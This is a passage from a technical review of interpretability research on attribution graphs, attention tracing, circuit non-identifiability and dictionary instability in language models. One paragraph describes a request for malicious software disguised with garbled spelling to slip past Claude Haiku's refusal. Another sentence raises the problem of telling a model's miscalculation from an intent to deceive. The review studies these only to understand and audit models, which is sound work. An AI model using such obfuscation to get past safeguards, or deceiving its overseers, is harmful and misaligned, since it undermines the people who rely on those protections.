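Anthropic's researchers addressed this problem a few months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ ( vᵢ · W vⱼ ) + bias and error terms

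where aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and their directions match with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such pairs to rank for every pair of positions.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads carried the effect that each arrow represents. Between transcoder features several layers apart, the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer and they can divide it among that layer's heads. However, effects that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, so the graph is less exact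 than one built with transcoders.

For the Sally prompt, the researchers found that the heads carrying "Sally" to the end of the text attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier set of heads had linked "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". To test this, they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" position, but only in the calculation of where the heads attend, leaving what the heads would copy unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

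This is good evidence that the features direct attention in the original model. However, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally".

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. The researchers suppressed these features at option B and added them at A or C, and they report that the model's answer changed in ways that support this mechanism. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question. Beyond that point, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, which kept the researchers from fully explaining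 the attention that the graph leaves out.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from the word "banana", and those inputs don't make clear why the answers differ. The difference is in which attention heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

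Explaining a position's score still doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because positions compete for shares of a head's attention. Suppose positions A, B and C have scores of 1, 3 and 1. B's share is e³ / (e + e³ + e), or about 79%. If C's score rises to 3, B's share falls to about 47%, although B's own score hasn't changed. The method gives the scores for all positions, but researchers have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere.

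An explanation based on one prompt can also be too narrow. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content by finding whatever the context has marked as relevant. Another head connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

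### Replacing attention or making it sparse

Another approach is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several early attempts at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement layer with many simple heads and found some that performed induction, but the results were messy and training was difficult. Multi-token transcoders worked better. Each of their features carries information from one position to others through a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature was restricted to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads.

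These transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues added these autoencoders to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because people could often guess the new features from the graph without them.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does compute its own attention patterns. It replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active at any token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cleaner and more specific versions of known heads, including induction heads. The research group OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer,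 Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of features that made it attend where it did.

These graphs fill a gap, but they replace more of the model with trained components. In an ordinary attribution graph, the paths between token positions run through the original model's attention weights. A trained substitute for attention may reproduce the outputs by a different method, just as a transcoder can. Other researchers analyze attention without a substitute. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which uses a single run of the original model to identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*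 (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few parts that people can interpret.

A more drastic solution is to change the language model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every connection between two positions a gate that is either open or closed, and continued training the model to

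minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ target

The target loss was close to each original model's loss, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Only 0.22% of attention connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo.

This made attention much easier to trace. Accounting for 90% of an arrow took on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, across ten attribution graphs for GPT-2. Finding which heads carried a graph's arrows took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2.

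But the simple graph describes the retrained model. GPT-2 could reorganise its attention during training, so the original may not have used those five heads in the same way, even though its loss was similar. The method is therefore most convincing if developers intend to use the sparse model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

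Many graphs still leave attention unexplained. The CLT-Forge library from Draye and colleagues freezes attention patterns, as is usual, but they plan to add an explanation of attention based on the sparse approach.

### Nodes with no inputs

When a path reaches an error node, the explanation stops there, because the node has no incoming arrows and no readable meaning.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where error nodes block the trace almost immediately. A user asked Haiku to write malicious software, but garbled the spelling and capitals to disguise the request. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before the reply. But nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They don't find this surprising, because transcoders learn from ordinary text and the request looked nothing like it.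 This is a serious limitation for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. In the replication report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important circuits. Adding attention to the graph can make this worse. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output features before settling on autoencoders at every layer, and found that errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph.

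A vague label on an ordinary feature can hide a gap in the explanation that an error node would make visible. Ameisen and colleagues say their feature descriptions are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when the features are active, so a path with no error nodes may still be only partly understood.

### Features that stay silent

Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are on by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names, or for questions with known answers, suppress them. So Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they leave out this part of the reason.

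Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a default input of 5, and features for a familiar name contribute −6. The total is −1, so the feature stays off. For an unfamiliar name, the −6 is absent and the feature comes on. Researchers can calculate both inputs even when the feature is off, if they know to include it. But its outgoing arrows are then all zero, because each is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The feature would therefore rank as irrelevant by influence score, even if switching it on would make the model decline to answer.

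Leaving out silent features matters most when a model makes something up. To explain why it answered a question without having the relevant information, we need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features when they should have been active.

Ameisen and colleagues found the silent features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works well when researchers already suspect which contrast matters, but attribution graphs are attractive partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active. The replication report from August 2025 still listed the search for important suppressive arrows as an open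 problem.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, by another group (Ferrando and colleagues), supports the general picture. It found directions that represent whether a model recognises a name. Steering along them could make the model refuse to answer questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions also disrupted the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. A graph with frozen attention would miss that effect even if it included the right features.

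### When the missing part is a common cause

An omission usually leaves a causal claim incomplete but true. In the Sally example, the model carried the name from its earlier position to the answer, so it is true that the earlier "Sally" produced the answer. Adding the attention circuit would extend that claim without contradicting it.

An arrow can be wrong when something missing from the graph causes both of the nodes it connects. Imagine that a head attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies two things to the final position, the label "B" and a mark meaning "correct". A later MLP reads only the label. Because the label and the mark always arrive together, a transcoder could learn to read half of its signal from each. If both have a strength of 4, its output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, the same as the MLP's, but the graph has equal arrows from the label and the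 mark.

The arrow from the mark is misleading. The mark and the answer go together because the head attended to option B, and the graph doesn't explain why it did. Erasing the mark at the final position would halve the transcoder's output to 2 but leave the MLP's at 4. Moving the head's attention to option C would not expose the mistake, because the mark would disappear and the support for B would fall, just as they would if the arrow were correct.

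Error nodes can also hide a common cause. If the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept that affects ten layers, the graph may show ten unrelated error nodes, even though all ten errors come from that concept.

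## Whether one behaviour has one circuit

Two researchers could describe different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, and both circuits could pass every test the researchers apply. Statisticians call a statistical model's parameters non-identifiable when several sets of values fit the data equally well. For instance, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't tell whether they are 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. Explanations of a neural network are non-identifiable in the same way if several incompatible ones meet the same standard. In that case, meeting the standard doesn't show that an explanation describes the actual mechanism.

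Most of the evidence comes from component circuits, and how much of it applies to attribution graphs depends on why the circuits differ.

### Every explanation of a small network

A network could compute XOR in at least two ways:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate values. When a and b are both true, "a OR b" and "a AND b" are true, while "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a" are false. So we should be able to look inside a network and find out which formula it uses.

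Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They listed every circuit in it and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, accepting a gate if the neuron's activity separated the gate's true cases from its false ones. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

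They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the formula with its value on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the formula and the network still gave the same output. Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of placing them in the network. Non-identifiability therefore affects tests that intervene on neurons as well as tests based only on outputs.

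The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts are too low, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

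XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. Stricter comparisons help, but may not single out one circuit. In a later experiment on similar networks, the two best XOR circuits remained hard to tell apart when the researchers added noise or used inputs far outside the training range. In a network trained without noise, one circuit handled noise better and another generalised better. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because several may be equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

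Language models also have much less spare capacity for any one task than these networks do. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. We therefore can't infer much from the huge counts for XOR about how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

Some researchers may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that any of them may be good enough if the aim is to predict or control the model, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations matters more when they differ on something we need to know, such as whether a model's false answer came from a mistaken calculation or an intention to deceive.

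### The ablation helps to define the circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for one and give it a faithfulness score. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2022, ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained:

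faithfulness = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John" with only the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model)

The score was 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and lower when they replaced values with those from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

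The circuit's score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. An average can also hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

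Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew how each model worked. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". A connection in this model carries information that the program uses only to tell the characters' positions. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same there, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit if researchers ablate with zeros, but not if they ablate with values from other inputs.

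Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when earlier researchers scored them against the circuit for zero ablation. But the methods used replacement values, and all three scored perfectly against the circuit for replacement values. So two circuits for one task can differ without contradicting each other, as long as the researchers say which ablation defines each circuit.

### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

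Differences between circuits are harder to justify when the ablation stays the same and only the sample of prompts changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit with each sample. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections the two circuits shared by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

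One cause is that a connection's importance varies a lot from prompt to prompt. For exact effects measured in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average. For the faster estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. On a task of completing a date with a later year, two versions of edge attribution patching found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one of the Llama models. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so they fit equally well, but their overlap was only 0.086, or three shared connections. Circuits for indirect object identification also varied widely in this model, but they disagreed with it on about 70–80% of prompts, so their instability reveals little about circuits that match the model well.

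*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings much more systematically. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether a second analyst with the same model and tools would reach the same conclusion. The study varies seven choices, including the ablation, the faithfulness metric and the size threshold, and takes every option from a published implementation. Combining these options gave 15,840 settings for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half of the settings, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the threshold.

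A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common claim, 41% of the total, was that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. Another 28% of claims were that a few components, mainly in late layers, produce it. Holding the faithfulness metric constant, which was the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs with different claims.

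The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. About 18% of pairs combine a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one.

Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size and removed size from the claim. Disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits carry some information about where the behaviour happens. The difference from random circuits was clearest for the smallest circuits. The comparison means little above a certain size, because a random selection of 1,000 connections touches every part of the model and always yields the same claim.

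One possible defence is that circuits can differ in structure but do the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Their agreement was hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, and a third had only ten connections. Many of the circuits that disagreed probably performed the task badly, and a careful analyst might have rejected them. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it.

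### Circuits that pruning creates

A search can also find a circuit that the original model doesn't use. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which almost all the weights are zero, hoping they would be easier to understand. They then pruned the models by learning which nodes to keep, so that a small circuit could perform a narrow task. A researcher later replicated the work and confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that people can interpret them. The researcher then looked for signs that the circuits were wrong.

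In one task, the model had to continue a short clause about a named person with "he" or "she". Pruning found circuits of about 10 nodes that did this well. The researcher then changed the task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible language model would have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a small and accurate circuit is clearly not enough to show that the model had a mechanism for the task.

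Removing most of the network also changed what the remaining nodes did. One node had positive values on male names in the original model but negative values on female names in the pruned one. One attention head focused on the name in the original but spread its attention evenly over all the words after pruning. Someone who studied only the pruned model would have been wrong about what both did in the original.

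The most informative test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender, or by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits did well on these sentences. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave it 81% on average. These circuits matched the model's answers on the pruning data but used a rule that the model can't have been using.

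The researcher expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning does not directly optimise performance on the task, but adds that someone should check. The reasoning is sound but limited. A procedure that can remove any nodes can remove several whose effects cancel out, and so produce almost any answer. Ablating random or adversarially chosen nodes makes this harder. Researchers instead prune an attribution graph by the influence each node has while all the others are still in place.

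### What remains a choice in an attribution graph

Researchers calculate an attribution graph rather than search for one. Their choice of transcoder, prompt and pruning threshold determines the graph, which rules out much of the variation among component circuits. A graph for one prompt also doesn't depend on how researchers sample a set of prompts. But the large differences between prompts in GPT-2 small are a reason not to treat one graph as an account of how a model performs a whole task.

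People can still label and group the features in different ways, as they could when interpreting XOR circuits. The choice of dictionary matters more because it determines which nodes a graph can contain. The two accounts of how Gemma recalls the MIT licence came from two kinds of transcoder applied to the same model and prompt. There is little systematic evidence on how often different dictionaries lead to different accounts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which automates the grouping of features, compares neuron and transcoder graphs for prompts about capitals, but calls the comparison a first step.

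Researchers could avoid the choice of dictionary by using the model's own neurons as nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs this way and found interpretable neurons linked to expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. Everyone who studies the model gets the same neurons, since there is no dictionary to retrain. But neurons are harder to interpret, because their weaker activity tends to mix several meanings. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from some of the better transcoders.

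### Retraining the same dictionary

Training a dictionary begins with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a dictionary revealed the units that the model uses, a different seed should lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. They trained two from different seeds, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single feature in the other dictionary.

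Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Training more dictionaries increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. So a feature can be easy to interpret and still not reappear when someone repeats the training.

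Transcoders, which attribution graphs use, have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pairs of smaller transcoders trained from different seeds, in addition to the million-feature pair described earlier.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a close match | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
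| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

The last column counts how often features are active, so it better indicates what a graph would contain. In the largest transcoder, fewer than one in seven activations came from a feature with a close match. The larger transcoders mostly gained features that were specific to one training run. This is worrying because the main studies of Claude used up to 30 million features.

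The reproducible features also cluster in the late layers of the graph. Most of the matched features in the smaller transcoders corresponded to single neurons. Such single-neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for nearly every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, but at most a third in early layers. The beginning of a graph, where the model interprets the prompt, may therefore depend more on the training run than the end does.

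### Different features in the same space

Two dictionaries can describe the same representations in a model even when a feature in one has no match in the other. Similarly, two surveyors can draw different axes on a map and both describe every point correctly. Their coordinates differ, but each set can be calculated from the other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in 96 sparse autoencoders that were trained on one layer of GPT-2 and differed only in their starting values. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder vectors had to match.

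The unstable features mattered less. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as parts of words. Although individual unstable features did not reappear in other runs, the unstable features in each run together covered largely the same set of directions.

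To test this explanation, the researchers created artificial data from features they had chosen. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane. Training recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed but seldom found the other 20 individually. The plane could be divided up in many equally good ways, and each run found a different one.

The type of dictionary also affects stability. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, 5–12% of features were unstable. In those that use JumpReLU, as the transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* do, 3–5% were unstable. An older design with a different sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activity less accurately. Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of the features in the main set-up were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

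*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports much higher stability in retrained autoencoders for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text. After retraining, 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature at the same index. Independent random starts would put similar features at different indices, so both runs probably began from the same dictionary. In that case, the result shows that features change little during further training, which is a much easier test.

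### Whether the graph survives

If two dictionaries describe the same space in different terms, a graph made with one may be translatable into a graph made with the other. Li (2026) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using sparse autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Li trained them from six seeds, calculated the effects of features in one layer on features in the next, and tried to reconstruct each graph from another seed's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than an empty graph.

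Matching each feature to a single feature in the other dictionary gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from that dictionary raised the score to 0.57. For the part of the graph that involves only active features, which is what researchers normally see, the score reached 0.85. Much of the structure therefore persists when the seed changes, if each feature can be matched to a combination of features instead of just one.

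However, the 0.85 relies on every feature in the second dictionary, including inactive ones. When Li used only the features active in the second dictionary, as an ordinary attribution graph does, the figure fell to 0.47. These autoencoders keep the 32 features with the highest scores at each token. If the 32nd feature scores 0.51 and the 33rd scores 0.49, the graph includes the 32nd and omits the 33rd, and with another seed their order may be reversed. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while a random tenth recovered only 11%.

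Li's graphs cover a single step between layers in a tiny model, and none of these studies retrained a transcoder and compared complete attribution graphs for the same prompts. But if transcoders behave similarly, a researcher shouldn't conclude much from whether one weakly active feature appears. Conclusions about a group of related features are safer, because another dictionary may divide the group differently but still cover the same directions.

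*CircuitSteer* (2026) offers some support for relying on groups, because a group's overall direction was more reliable than its list of edges. The paper's method finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and averages the features' directions into vectors for steering the model. When the researchers drew a new sample of examples, the circuits shared 58% of their edges for one behaviour and 77% for another. The steering vectors were nearly the same each time, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, and reduced the unwanted behaviour by similar amounts.

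Researchers can also make the dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new autoencoder from them. It reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of many features, but few of the features reappeared across seeds. Reappearance is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a clear label is.

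Agreement between transcoders trained from different seeds is not evidence that the model uses the feature they share. If an "Austin" direction that the model doesn't use still predicts a layer's output on ordinary text, transcoders trained from many seeds could all learn to read it. Cross-layer transcoders could also all learn the same shortcut, because their sparsity penalty rewards it whatever the seed. Their graphs would then agree with one another but be wrong about the original model.

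## Distributed computation and specialised circuits

If removing a feature that looks important in an attribution graph doesn't change the model's answer, the graph may be wrong about the original model, or the model may have spread the work so widely that no single part is necessary. Researchers call the second possibility distributed computation, but they use the term for three different arrangements.

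A model can spread one concept over many units. If ten neurons each carry a tenth of the signal for "Texas", removing one weakens the concept slightly, but changing all ten together can change the answer. A model can also run several paths in parallel that each contribute to the answer, so removing one path weakens the answer or makes part of it wrong. Finally, a model can have a backup that does little until the main part fails and then takes over, so removing the main part changes little.

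A specialised circuit carries information specific to one behaviour, and removing it harms that behaviour but does not affect others. The simplest kind is a single chain in which every link is necessary. The table compares this chain with the distributed arrangements and with correlates that the model never uses, like the unread "Austin" direction.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one part | Effect of removing all the parts |
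|---|---|---|
| Single specialised chain | This behaviour fails and others continue | This behaviour fails and others continue |
| Concept spread over ten neurons | The concept weakens slightly | The concept disappears |
| Parallel paths | The answer weakens or is partly wrong | The answer fails |
| Main part and backup | Little changes | The answer fails |
| Unused correlates | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

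Distributed computation is as causal as any other kind. When several parts of a model produce an output together, removing one may barely change the output, even though that part contributed to it. Removing parts one at a time can therefore easily make a contributing part look irrelevant. Removing several together helps to distinguish the parts that contribute from those that don't.

A circuit can also be both distributed and specialised. For example, ten neurons might share the signal for "Texas" and do nothing else. A single part might be necessary for a behaviour without being specialised, because many other behaviours also depend on it.

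### Separate paths for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses parallel paths to add two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. They could label the features unusually well because they plotted each one's activity on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, rather than guessing its meaning from samples of text.

In the attribution graph, one path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate "6 + 9" features, which promote sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and some of their features respond to sums near 92. The last digit and the estimate together determine the answer, since 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. Almost no features represent the full answer until the last layers.

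Haiku needs some intermediate step, such as the "6 + 9" step, to add two numbers. A feature adds up the signals it receives from the two numbers and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The wrong sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four signals in different pairs, so their combined total is the same as that of the two right sums. At least one wrong sum must therefore switch the feature on as well. The same limit applies to ordinary neurons. It explains why a general "sum is 5" feature can't work in one step, but it doesn't show that Haiku's own intermediate step is a lookup table.

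The researchers then set each group of features in the original model to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the whole last-digit path and left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size disrupted the features for sums near 92 and left the last-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence for separate paths, because a general disruption of the model's arithmetic would have damaged both.

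The answers fit the graph less well. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. But with "ends in 9" suppressed, the model answered 91, when the same pattern would give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such "numerology". The experiments support the claim about which path controls which part of the answer, but nobody has explained what the last-digit path calculates when one of its inputs is reversed.

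Earlier work that didn't use transcoders also supports the division into paths. Nikankin and colleagues studied the neurons of other language models and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that together produce the right answer. Many of these rules match Haiku's features.

Parallel paths also appear in factual recall. In the prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features strongly reduced support for "basketball", but had a comparatively small effect on the other set of features.

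### Separate features on a continuous ring

A model might store last digits as positions on a ring, with 6 next to 7, even though "ends in 6" and "ends in 7" look like separate entries in a dictionary. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues compare with their own, found small subspaces of a model's activity that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the model's ability to add. This fits a "clock" method, in which the model adds numbers by combining angles, much as moving a clock hand 5 hours on from 9 brings it to 2.

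A smooth curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold, and sparse features can divide one into pieces. For example, a model might place each last digit d on a circle, at an angle of 36 × d degrees. A feature aligned with the direction of the digit 5 would then receive a signal of 1 for a 5, about 0.81 for a 4 or a 6, and about 0.31 for a 3 or a 7. With a threshold of 0.9 it would be an "ends in 5" feature, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would respond to 4, 5 and 6. Ten narrow features would cover the circle, and a graph would show them as ten separate nodes, even though the model represents the digit as a single position in two dimensions.

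These features would still have causal effects, because pushing the model's activation along a feature's direction moves it along the circle or off it. But it would be a mistake to treat the boundaries between the features as part of the model, since another dictionary could divide the circle differently.

The ring also gives a different prediction for the addition experiment. Reversing a position on a circle of ten digits gives the opposite digit, so 6 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 4. Both interventions should then give an answer ending in 0, because 1 + 9 and 6 + 4 are both 10. Haiku's answers of 98 and 91 don't fit this either. This rules out only a very simple version of the idea, since the model may use several rings at once and the suppressed features may carry only part of the signal.

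Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They suspect that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are artefacts of a periodic representation. But some important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, have no natural description in terms of rings. The evidence so far suggests that features and rings each capture only part of how models add.

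### Twelve prompts without a shared feature

Dictionaries also split concepts that don't lie on any obvious curve. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A real "say 'during'" feature should be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them, and features from larger transcoders tended to be narrower.

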